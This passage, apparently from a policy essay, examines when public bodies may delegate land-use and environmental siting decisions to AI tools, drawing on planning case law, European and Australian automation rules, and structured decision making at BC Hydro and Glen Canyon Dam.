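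If the parliament votes for a published formula with fixed weights, it has made the value judgement itself, much as it does when it passes a tax table. But if it votes to follow whatever a language model recommends, it hasn't chosen any particular weights. The rule may then change without a vote when the supplier replaces the model, and legislators may not notice.

The next majority must also be able to repeal the rule, or today's voters would be overruling future ones. But repeal can't undo some land-use decisions. A new council can repeal a formula that protected too much marsh and let people build there, but if the formula allowed building on the marsh, repeal won't bring the marsh back. An elected body should therefore be slower to bind itself to a rule that permits irreversible losses. Mushkani wants cities to treat AI systems as something they commission and periodically recommission.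 A fixed expiry date would have a similar effect, since the rule would lapse unless councillors voted to renew it.

Some rules would be illegitimate even if a majority voted for them. Christiano thinks that a democratic assembly has no authority when it clearly violates the equality that gives it authority. His example is a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. A formula that openly counted tenants' losses at half the value of owners' losses would arguably fail for the same reason.

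The last requirement is a way to challenge the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls this "a credible second look" and warns that it must be more than theatre. If a routing formula left out school playgrounds, somebody would need the power to move the line, and councillors should then add playgrounds to the formula. The philosopher Seth Lazar says in *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the algorithmic city, that laws must be public and open to comment before officials apply them, and that people must be able to contest the results. Lazar thinks the values behind these requirements are fundamental, and that written law is only one way to realise them. If he is right, a government could apply its rules through code and still respect those values, as long as it built in notice and appeals.

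### Weight in English planning law

Parliament could write a siting formula into English law, but a council exercising powers under an Act of Parliament has less freedom to bind itself. The leading judgment on the weight given to planning considerations is *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Tesco and another developer each wanted to build a superstore in Witney, a congested Oxfordshire town with a single bridge. Tesco offered £6.6m to pay for a link road with a second river crossing. The minister thought the store would add only slightly to the traffic, so he gave the offer little or no weight and approved the rival scheme, which left Witney without the new road.

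The judges upheld the minister's decision without saying that he was right. They held that courts decide which considerations are relevant, but the council or minister decides how much weight to give each, unless the choice is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Lord Hoffmann wrote that the minister could also lawfully have chosen Tesco because of the road. He admitted that this deference may make decisions less transparent, but accepted that as a drawback of a system "based upon central and local political responsibility".

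Under the judgment, a planning authority may give a relevant consideration no weight if it has rational planning grounds, but it may not ignore one because it forgot about it or wrongly thought that a policy ruled it out. In a scoring formula, both cases look the same. If the loss of a playground doesn't affect the score, councillors may have decided that it shouldn't, or the programmer may never have thought of playgrounds. A council that simply adopted the score would have acted lawfully in the first case and probably unlawfully in the second.

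English courts also forbid authorities to fetter their discretion, which means deciding in advance to apply a policy whatever the facts of a case. Authorities may still have firm policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry had refused the company a grant for gas cylinders because they cost about £20 each and it didn't subsidise items under £25, although the company had spent over £4m on them in total. The House of Lords accepted the rule, provided the ministry would still listen to anyone with something new to say.

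A planning case from the previous year is closer to delegation. Lavender, a gravel company, wanted to dig on farmland in Surrey. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection, so the housing minister refused this one. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague make his decision. A council that refused every application a program advised against would be open to the same complaint. Its position might be weaker, since the agriculture minister was at least answerable to Parliament.

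None of this forbids formulas. In *Tesco*, Lord Hoffmann described a case from South Northamptonshire, where the council expected the small town of Towcester to double in population. The council worked out the cost of new schools, a bypass and other facilities, then divided the bill among developers according to how much planning permission raised the value of their land. The Court of Appeal upheld the formula as a practical and legitimate way to share the cost. But the council had chosen it for a stated purpose, and developers could check the arithmetic.

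The law on who may decide is more of an obstacle to full automation. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council hand its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and computers aren't on that list. Parliament can authorise computers to make decisions, as it did in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions provided an officer is responsible for operating it.

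The duty to give reasons puts a subtler pressure on councillors to follow the tool. In 2016 the Court of Appeal quashed permission for more than 500 homes in protected countryside because the planning committee had not adequately explained why it departed from its officers' advice. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). Councillors who follow their officers' report can usually rely on the reasons in it. So if AI drafts the report, councillors face extra work only when they disagree with it, because they must then write an explanation that will survive in court. The rule is sensible for important cases, but it adds to automation bias.

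### Limits on automation elsewhere

Germany has the clearest statutory limit. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate a decision in an individual case only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to make a judgement that courts won't fully re-examine). German building law generally entitles an applicant to a permit if the project complies with the rules, so a legislature could allow a computer to issue the permit. Exempting a project from the local plan is discretionary, so under section 35a an official has to decide.

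That matches the line between facts and values fairly well, but not perfectly. Where a German town has no detailed plan for a site, a new building must fit in with its surroundings. German courts treat this as a legal question that they can review in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. Section 35a by itself therefore wouldn't stop a legislature from automating the decision, yet neighbours can disagree about whether a building fits in just as they disagree about other values. The section also covers only full automation, so an official who signs every draft without reading it has technically complied. A later statute can also make an exception.

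European data protection law is of limited use in land-use cases. Danaher quotes a 1995 directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive, and its Article 22 gives a similar right where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR protects individuals whose personal data an organisation processes, so a homeowner who applies for a loft conversion might be able to use this right, but a wind farm company couldn't. A village that loses its fishing ground to a reserve that a program designed probably couldn't either, because the program processed data about fish and boats.

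Article 22 may still apply to some tools that officially only advise. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. By that reasoning, a planning tool's recommendation could count as the decision if officers almost always follow it. Britain is no longer bound by new rulings of that court, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than before. People can still contest these decisions, and a decision falls outside the rules only if human involvement in it is "meaningful".

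In 2017 a Dutch court, the Council of State, dealt more directly with a land-use tool, the nitrogen calculator AERIUS. It worried that people challenging a permit would face a "black box", since they couldn't tell which choices the calculation rested on. The court told the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. This requirement protects neighbours and conservation groups as well as applicants, and it applies even though an official signs the permit. The ruling is a better model than Article 22 for most land-use decisions.

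By contrast, Australian statutes such as the Migration Act 1958 (section 495A) let a minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treat those decisions as the minister's own. The minister is then legally responsible but doesn't have to look at the case. Without such a provision, an Australian court may find that no decision was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer couldn't rely on it. Requiring a human mental process can therefore hurt citizens if it lets public bodies disown what their computers wrote.

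The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the Australian government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Requiring a person to be responsible would help, but for environmental approvals, the framework would also need to identify which decisions involve the minister's discretion.

### Rights to take part

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in most of Europe the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers many of the decisions discussed here, including those on overhead power lines of at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 km long, such as the Norwich to Tilbury line.

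Under the Aarhus Convention, the public must be able to take part early, "when all options are open". The authority must take due account of what they say and publish its decision with reasons. People with a sufficient interest, including environmental groups, can challenge the decision's legality in court. The convention bars discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, so a Dutch birdwatcher, for instance, could comment on an English estuary. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders have no say.

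A public body could comply with these rules on paper and still use software in a way that defeats their purpose. If a ministry uses an optimiser to compare thousands of possible reserve networks, publishes only the top-ranked one and then invites comments, the other options may already be closed in practice. Officials will be reluctant to give up a plan they have called optimal, and residents can't easily propose an alternative without the software. The ministry may also fail in its duty to take due account of comments if a language model summarises them and no official reads the originals. It is uncertain whether a good summary would satisfy the convention, but if the summary left out an important objection, the person who raised it would have a strong complaint.

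Decision-makers can take due account of residents' views without following them, so the convention gives residents much less power than the right to consent that Indigenous peoples can claim over their lands. That seems right for most decisions. If every affected group had a veto, nobody could build a power line, and the bill payers and future residents who need one would go without.

### What people accept

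Surveys could show whether the public shares the philosophers' worries. The University of Southern Denmark reports that Danes think AI can be more competent than people at some tasks, such as issuing speeding tickets. They are content for public bodies to use it as support, but want a person to make the final decision. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich found a similar pattern in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), an experiment with 572 people. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results no worse when politicians and AI decided together than when politicians decided alone, though they thought joint decisions gave citizens less of a say.

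People's acceptance of AI also depends on the type of decision. Horvath, James and colleagues, in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain to choose between hypothetical systems for handling visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable. For parking permits, though, people preferred limited human input to broad human discretion, perhaps because they wanted the same rule for everyone on the street. High accuracy and a right of appeal also made systems more acceptable, and involving a private company made them less so.

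There is less evidence about planning itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a survey in which Australians were generally more optimistic than Hong Kong residents about AI in urban services. People who associated AI with analytics and prediction were more supportive of using it in urban planning than those who associated it with humanoid robots or dystopias. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "AI" means, and a council that asks residents about "AI in planning" should specify whether it means a flood model or a program that rejects applications for house extensions. In New Zealand, researchers spoke to planners, policymakers, Māori leaders and software developers. The University of Auckland's *Can AI-driven city planning be fair and inclusive?* (2025) reports that many welcomed gains in efficiency, while others worried about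 bias and accountability.

Whether people accept a real decision also depends heavily on whether they get the outcome they want. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) found that this mattered far more than the fairness of the procedure. Procedure may still matter a little to people who lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 181 people in which an AI-supported process raised perceived legitimacy even though the decisions went against the participants. But the study was small and the vote was hypothetical, so participants didn't risk a real loss, such as losing their fishing ground.

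If surveys one day showed that most people were happy for AI to choose sites, that wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. A decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Many Australians accepted an illegitimate decision when they paid their Robodebt bills, because they wrongly assumed the government had got the law and the arithmetic right. On the Great Barrier Reef, some fishers will never accept the closures, but the process was legitimate because they had two chances to comment and a parliament they helped elect could have rejected the map.

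Another problem is that most respondents to a national survey live nowhere near the site, and they can find it easy to accept a program that routes pylons past someone else's village. Even a survey of the village would be a poor test if residents could not know what the program had left out.

Surveys are more useful for finding out why people object. Residents who reject a tool because they can't appeal its decisions have identified a fault that the council can fix, while those who reject it because it approved a block of flats next door have mainly shown that they don't want the flats. To find out whether appeals work, though, researchers would have to count from the case files how often a good objection changed the decision.

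## How can a tool inform the choice without making it?

People with the right to decide still need to know what each option would do, and to whom. Structured decision making is a procedure for working this out while keeping forecasts separate from value judgements. Industry Canada's *Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making* (2009) describes how BC Hydro, a publicly owned electricity company in British Columbia, uses it in five steps, from defining the problem to clarifying the trade-offs. Somebody then has to decide and later check whether the decision worked.

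| Step | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the problem | Assist, by finding past decisions and complaints | Settle what is open to change and who takes part |
| State objectives | Assist, by sorting comments into themes | Say what matters and agree how to measure it |
| Create alternatives | Assist, by generating and combining options | Add options that no database contains |
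| Predict consequences | Carry out most of the work | Supply local knowledge and test the forecasts |
| Discuss trade-offs | Assist, by showing how the ranking changes with the weights | Argue about what is worth giving up |
| Decide | Nothing | Choose, and explain why |
| Monitor | Carry out most of the measurement | Judge whether the results call for a change |

Time spent on objectives can make the later steps much easier. On the Puntledge River on Vancouver Island, kayakers wanted more water in the river, while BC Hydro wanted to send it through its turbines. When the two sides discussed why they wanted the water, they found that the kayakers needed only a moderate flow, in daylight, from Friday to Sunday, with enough notice to plan a trip. BC Hydro sometimes had to release water before a storm to prevent floods, so it agreed to announce these releases and to time them for weekend daylight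 where it could. According to Industry Canada's account, which is favourable to the company, no electricity was lost. An optimiser with "water for kayakers" in its formula would have looked for a compromise between two demands that conflicted less than they seemed to.

Software can help people think of alternatives. In *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis*, Choi (2026) used a language model to extract policies from American cities' climate plans, then built a system that finds cities with similar policies. This could save a planner a lot of reading, but a city that has run out of ideas might learn more from places whose policies differ from its own.

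The forecasts go into a consequence table, with a column for each option and a row for each objective. In Industry Canada's sample table, option B earns $250,000 more than option A and disturbs 6 hectares of wetland instead of 10. The risk to soil is the same. But B has 16 km of line near tall trees instead of 14, so it is probably less reliable. To choose between A and B, officials only have to decide whether having 2 km less line near tall trees justifies giving up $250,000 and disturbing 4 more hectares of wetland. They don't need to know what a hectare of wetland is worth in general.

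Participants may put more effort into this work if they know what will happen to their advice. Landcare Research's *Structured Decision Making for Collaborative Planning* describes a New Zealand council that kept its legal power to decide but promised in good faith to carry out whatever a local water group agreed on, provided it was consistent with the law and the council's higher policies.

Monitoring is most useful when experts disagree about a decision's effects. *Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) describes a dispute over the Bridge River in British Columbia, where some scientists expected more water to help young salmon and others expected faster currents to harm them. The committee recommended testing several flows. At the first flow, the total number of young salmon and trout rose, mostly in a stretch that had been dry, but young chinook salmon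 declined farther downstream. The results improved the forecasts, but people still had to decide how much electricity to give up, and for which fish.

### Nineteen ways to run a dam

Glen Canyon Dam holds back the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon. Its water releases generate electricity but also affect sandbanks, rafting, trout fishing, places that matter to several tribes, and the humpback chub, then an endangered fish. The federal government wanted a plan for the next 20 years of releases. Runge, LaGory and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Analysis to Support Development of the Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental...*, compared seven alternatives, some in several versions, for a total of 19 strategies. Computer models predicted how each strategy would perform on 18 measures.

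The Interior Department invited 27 federal, state, tribal and private organisations to give their weights, and 14 did. They used swing weights, so each organisation compared, for instance, a rise from 3,000 to 8,500 adult chub with a rise from $120m to $200m a year in the value of electricity. The two federal agencies in charge averaged their weights, which left 13 sets. The same version of Alternative D ranked first under ten of these. Alternative B ranked first for two groups that buy the dam's power, and Alternative G, which did more to restore natural processes such as beach building, ranked first for the Grand Canyon's river guides.

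For years, people had explained their disagreements about the dam as disagreements about the science. The analysts therefore tried 16 combinations of scientific assumptions, including different estimates of how much trout harm young chub. For 11 of the 13 sets of weights, changing the assumptions never changed which strategy came first. The choice depended on which goals people cared about most, and hardly at all on who was right about the trout. This finding covers only the uncertainties and strategies that the analysts examined. Runge and colleagues say the science might have mattered more if the options had included a device to control water temperature.

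The comparison also helped people design a better option. After a first round of results, the planners combined features of Alternatives C and E to make Alternative D. Versions of D scored higher on average than versions of C or E under every set of weights. The government adopted D in December 2016. According to St. George News' *Interior Department releases final impact statement for Glen Canyon Dam adaptive management* (2016), the government's preferred plan continued the release of large experimental flows when sediment and river conditions were suitable. The agencies in charge had helped create D, so their choice of it doesn't prove that the analysis changed their minds.

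The analysis also left out a good deal. Four of the government's 12 goals had no measure. The tribes' goals included respect for life and the sacred integrity of the canyons, but the weighting form had only three measures under its tribal heading: the amount of marsh vegetation and how often managers would use each of two fish-control methods. The Pueblo of Zuni was among the 13 organisations that gave no weights. Runge and colleagues advise officials to treat the results as one source of information among many.

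### Keeping the choice open

If a tool shows only the "best" plan, people can't see how close the others came. At Glen Canyon, between 2 and 11 strategies effectively tied for first under most organisations' weights, because their order depended on how much water the river would carry in future.

Analysts can search for such near-optimal plans. Downey Brill, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins described one method, with a land-use example, in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). The program first finds the best plan. The user then sets how much worse another plan may be, and the program looks within that limit for the plan that differs most from the first.

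The four parcels that an agency could buy to protect four species show why it is useful to see more than the cheapest plan. The cheapest plan that covers every species is to buy B and D, which costs 7 units of money. If the agency will accept plans that cost up to 15% more, the program also finds A and C, which costs 8. This second plan uses completely different land and lets 50 more households keep their grazing for 1 more unit.

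A map of how often each parcel appears in good plans would be less helpful here. Each of the four parcels appears in one of the two plans, so all four would get the same shade, and the map wouldn't show that A is a good purchase with C but a poor one with B.

Analysts can also report the range of weights over which an option stays ahead. Suppose site S scores 8 on habitat and 3 on public access, while site T scores 5 and 7. If habitat has weight w and access has the rest, the totals are

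S = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

T = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

S is ahead only when the habitat weight w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Two councillors who would give habitat weights of 0.6 and 0.9 can stop arguing, because they both prefer S. If their weights are 0.5 and 0.6, the small difference leads them to prefer different options, and they should discuss it. The threshold also shows how much the survey matters. If ecologists lower S's habitat score from 8 to 7, S needs a weight above 2/3, and the councillor at 0.6 switches to T.

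T ranks first over the longer part of the range of weights, but that is no reason to choose it. The length of that part depends on how the analyst scaled the scores, and it doesn't measure how many people hold those weights.

Groups with different values can sometimes agree on where to start. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Non-native fish control below Glen Canyon Dam* (2011) reports on two workshops where agencies and tribes discussed how to protect the chub from trout. The analysts kept each group's values separate instead of averaging them. Every group's top-ranked options involved removing trout from a stretch of river well upstream of the chub's main population, and removing them closer to the chub only as a backup.

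Neither technique shows who would be worse off. Suppose two reserve designs each lengthen residents' journeys by two minutes on average. One adds two minutes for everybody, while the other adds 20 minutes for a tenth of residents and nothing for the rest. A map of gains and losses makes the difference obvious. It should come with a count of households, because a large farm takes up more of a map than a crowded street. It also needs a list of people who use the area but don't live there, such as crews who fish there for one month a year.

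Finally, outsiders can test a result only if they have the objectives, weights, data and code. Runge and colleagues published every organisation's score for all 19 strategies. The river guides' weights gave their first choice, Alternative G, a score of 0.669 and the best version of D 0.662, so D was almost as good for them. But under the weights of one power buyers' group, every version of D ranked below leaving the dam's operation unchanged. An average across all the organisations would have hidden both facts. Most residents can't run the code, so a council that wants a result tested may have to pay an independent analyst.

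### Does taking part change anything?

British Columbia has completed 23 water use plans with these methods, and the committees reached consensus on 22. That is an impressive record, but the people reporting it had a stake in the programme. Mattison was the official responsible for water licences while the committees drew up the plans, and one of his co-authors sat on a committee. No similar rivers went through a different process for comparison. BC Hydro also had other reasons to agree. It faced lawsuits and regulatory pressure if it did nothing, and the programme's principles allowed for compensation if it gave up water rights.

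Reaching consensus could take a lot of work. On the Coquitlam River, the process took more than three years and 70 meetings. In one 12-hour session, members blocked every option for the river's flow, then agreed to collect more data. They eventually accepted a version of a plan called "Share the Pain", which more than doubled the river's minimum flow and cost BC Hydro $1m to $2m a year. *Prototyping structured decision making for water resource management in the San Francisco Bay-Delta* (2024) reports an encouraging start in California, where a group agreed on four objectives and proposed 14 actions. But it warns that the full process can take years and is sometimes the wrong approach.

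A plan that people agree on doesn't necessarily work. Salmon numbers on the Coquitlam have improved considerably, although habitat restoration also contributed. On the Cheakamus River, the one place where the committee failed to agree, monitoring up to 2014 found no improvement in rainbow trout. A train derailment had spilled 40,000 litres of caustic soda there in 2005, so it is hard to tell how much of the trout result was due to the plan.

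Research on participatory modelling, in which people affected by a problem help build a computer model of it, has a similar weakness. Etiënne Rouwette, Jac Vennix and Theo van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases for *Group Model Building Effectiveness* (2002). Most reported benefits such as better understanding and more commitment to the result, but few studies had a control group. Residents can also inform a model. *Artificial intelligence enabled participatory planning* (2023), a review of 97 papers, describes a project in Atlanta where residents' contributions made a model of house prices more accurate. It also found that most research was about delivering information to the public, and only a few papers aimed to give people a larger share in the decision.

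Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation have better controls but less at stake. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and members' views tended to move closer together. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave people an assistant that suggested more respectful wording during online chats about gun control. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy didn't change.

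That null result is partly reassuring, since a council would have reason to worry about an assistant that quietly changed people's views. The result also suggests that a more civil meeting about pylons could end with the same disagreement about the route. Even the agreement in the British experiment may not carry over to siting, since people may find it much easier to approve a well-worded statement than to accept a particular site.

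### Tests for delegating a task

Before a public body delegates a task to a tool, it can ask whether the rule is settled, whether errors are reversible, whether affected people can contest the result, and whether anyone can check the outcome. Some governments already use similar tests. German law bars authorities from fully automating discretionary decisions, which in effect limits full automation to cases where the rule is settled. Canada's 2019 federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by their likely effects, including how long these last and how hard they are to reverse. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision.

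Deng and colleagues propose differential delegation, which assigns tasks based largely on what language models do well or badly. The list of suitable tasks would therefore change as models improve, whereas the four tests depend mainly on the task itself.

| Task | Is the rule settled? | Are errors reversible? | Can affected people contest it? | Can anyone check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
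| Setback check | Yes | Yes, before building starts | Yes, by measuring again | Yes |
| Species mapping | Mostly, apart from how much evidence is enough | Yes, until someone acts on the map | Yes, if the records are public | Yes, by field survey |
| Site shortlist | No | Yes, if rejected sites can return | Only if they can see the rejected sites | Partly |
| Loft extension | Size limits yes, "character" no | Rarely, once it is built | The applicant can appeal, but neighbours can't | Size and light yes, character no |
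| Boundary change | No | Slowly and at great expense | Mainly through consultation and elections | Costs partly, fairness no |
| Reserve network | No | Closures yes, extinctions no | Depends on their legal rights | Wildlife partly, fairness no |

A good answer to one test doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A government could reopen a closed fishing ground within a year, but that doesn't settle whose fishing ground it should close. The answers also depend on how the result is used. An error on a species map does little harm until someone acts on it, but the harm may be permanent if a developer clears a wood because the map shows nothing there.

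Shortlisting sites is the task most likely to look safer than it is, because it seems to leave the decision for later. *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification* ranks places around Austin, Texas, for electric car chargers. Following a federal laboratory's method, it counts residents' income and race in urban areas but not in rural ones. A poor rural district therefore gets no priority for being poor and may never reach the shortlist. A reviewer could confirm every calculation and still miss this, because the problem is a rule that the people affected haven't agreed to. The paper calls for using community feedback to audit automated decisions, which would at least give rural residents a chance to object.

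Even a task that passes all four tests leaves some work for people. For the setback check, someone has to confirm that the program measures from the part of the building the rule specifies, whether that is the wall or the roof edge.

### Who decides what the tool shows?

A tool that only informs a choice still shapes it, because somebody decides what to show. We can add a third site, U, to the earlier example, with scores of 7 on habitat and 5 on access. U ranks first whenever habitat's weight is between 1/2 and 2/3. A councillor who gives habitat a weight of 0.6 would choose U if she saw it. If officials leave U out, the same software ranks S first, and its calculation is correct in both cases.

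British Columbia's water planning shows how much officials can settle before a meeting starts. The planning committees had to accept the existing dams. They could not consider past flooding, resettlement or the loss of traditional fisheries, which were among the main grievances of the First Nations. On the Columbia and Peace rivers, which produce much of the province's electricity, the government also limited in advance how much dam operations could change.

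An officer who writes a report by hand also chooses what to include, so doing without the tool wouldn't remove the problem. It matters more whether people can change the list of options and measures while this can still affect the decision. At Glen Canyon, the planners saw the first results and then added the option that eventually won. On the Cheakamus, half of the remaining committee members rejected the measures of fish habitat because these gave too little credit to side channels that engineers had built for fish. They objected late, after the models had produced results, and the committee split eight to eight. The provincial regulator then held public hearings and recommended higher summer flows for rafting and a review after five years instead of 20.

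A public body can make such changes easier. It can ask people to approve the measures before anyone runs the model, when they don't yet know which option each measure will favour. It can publish the options it rejected, with reasons. It can also run its critics' proposals through the same model, as Britain's Electricity System Operator did with four community designs for East Anglia's grid. And it can show the options in no particular order, so that none looks like the official favourite.

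Some people will still reject the exercise, and they may be right to. The St'át'imc, whose territory includes the Bridge River, attended the planning committee's meetings only as observers. They negotiated separately with the province and BC Hydro, and in 2011 signed a settlement that covered past and future harm from the dams. The final water plan included their proposals, such as shutting down a power station each year while young salmon migrate. The negotiations delayed the plan by eight years, but the committee's rules didn't allow it to consider those grievances, so it could not have settled them by adjusting its weights.
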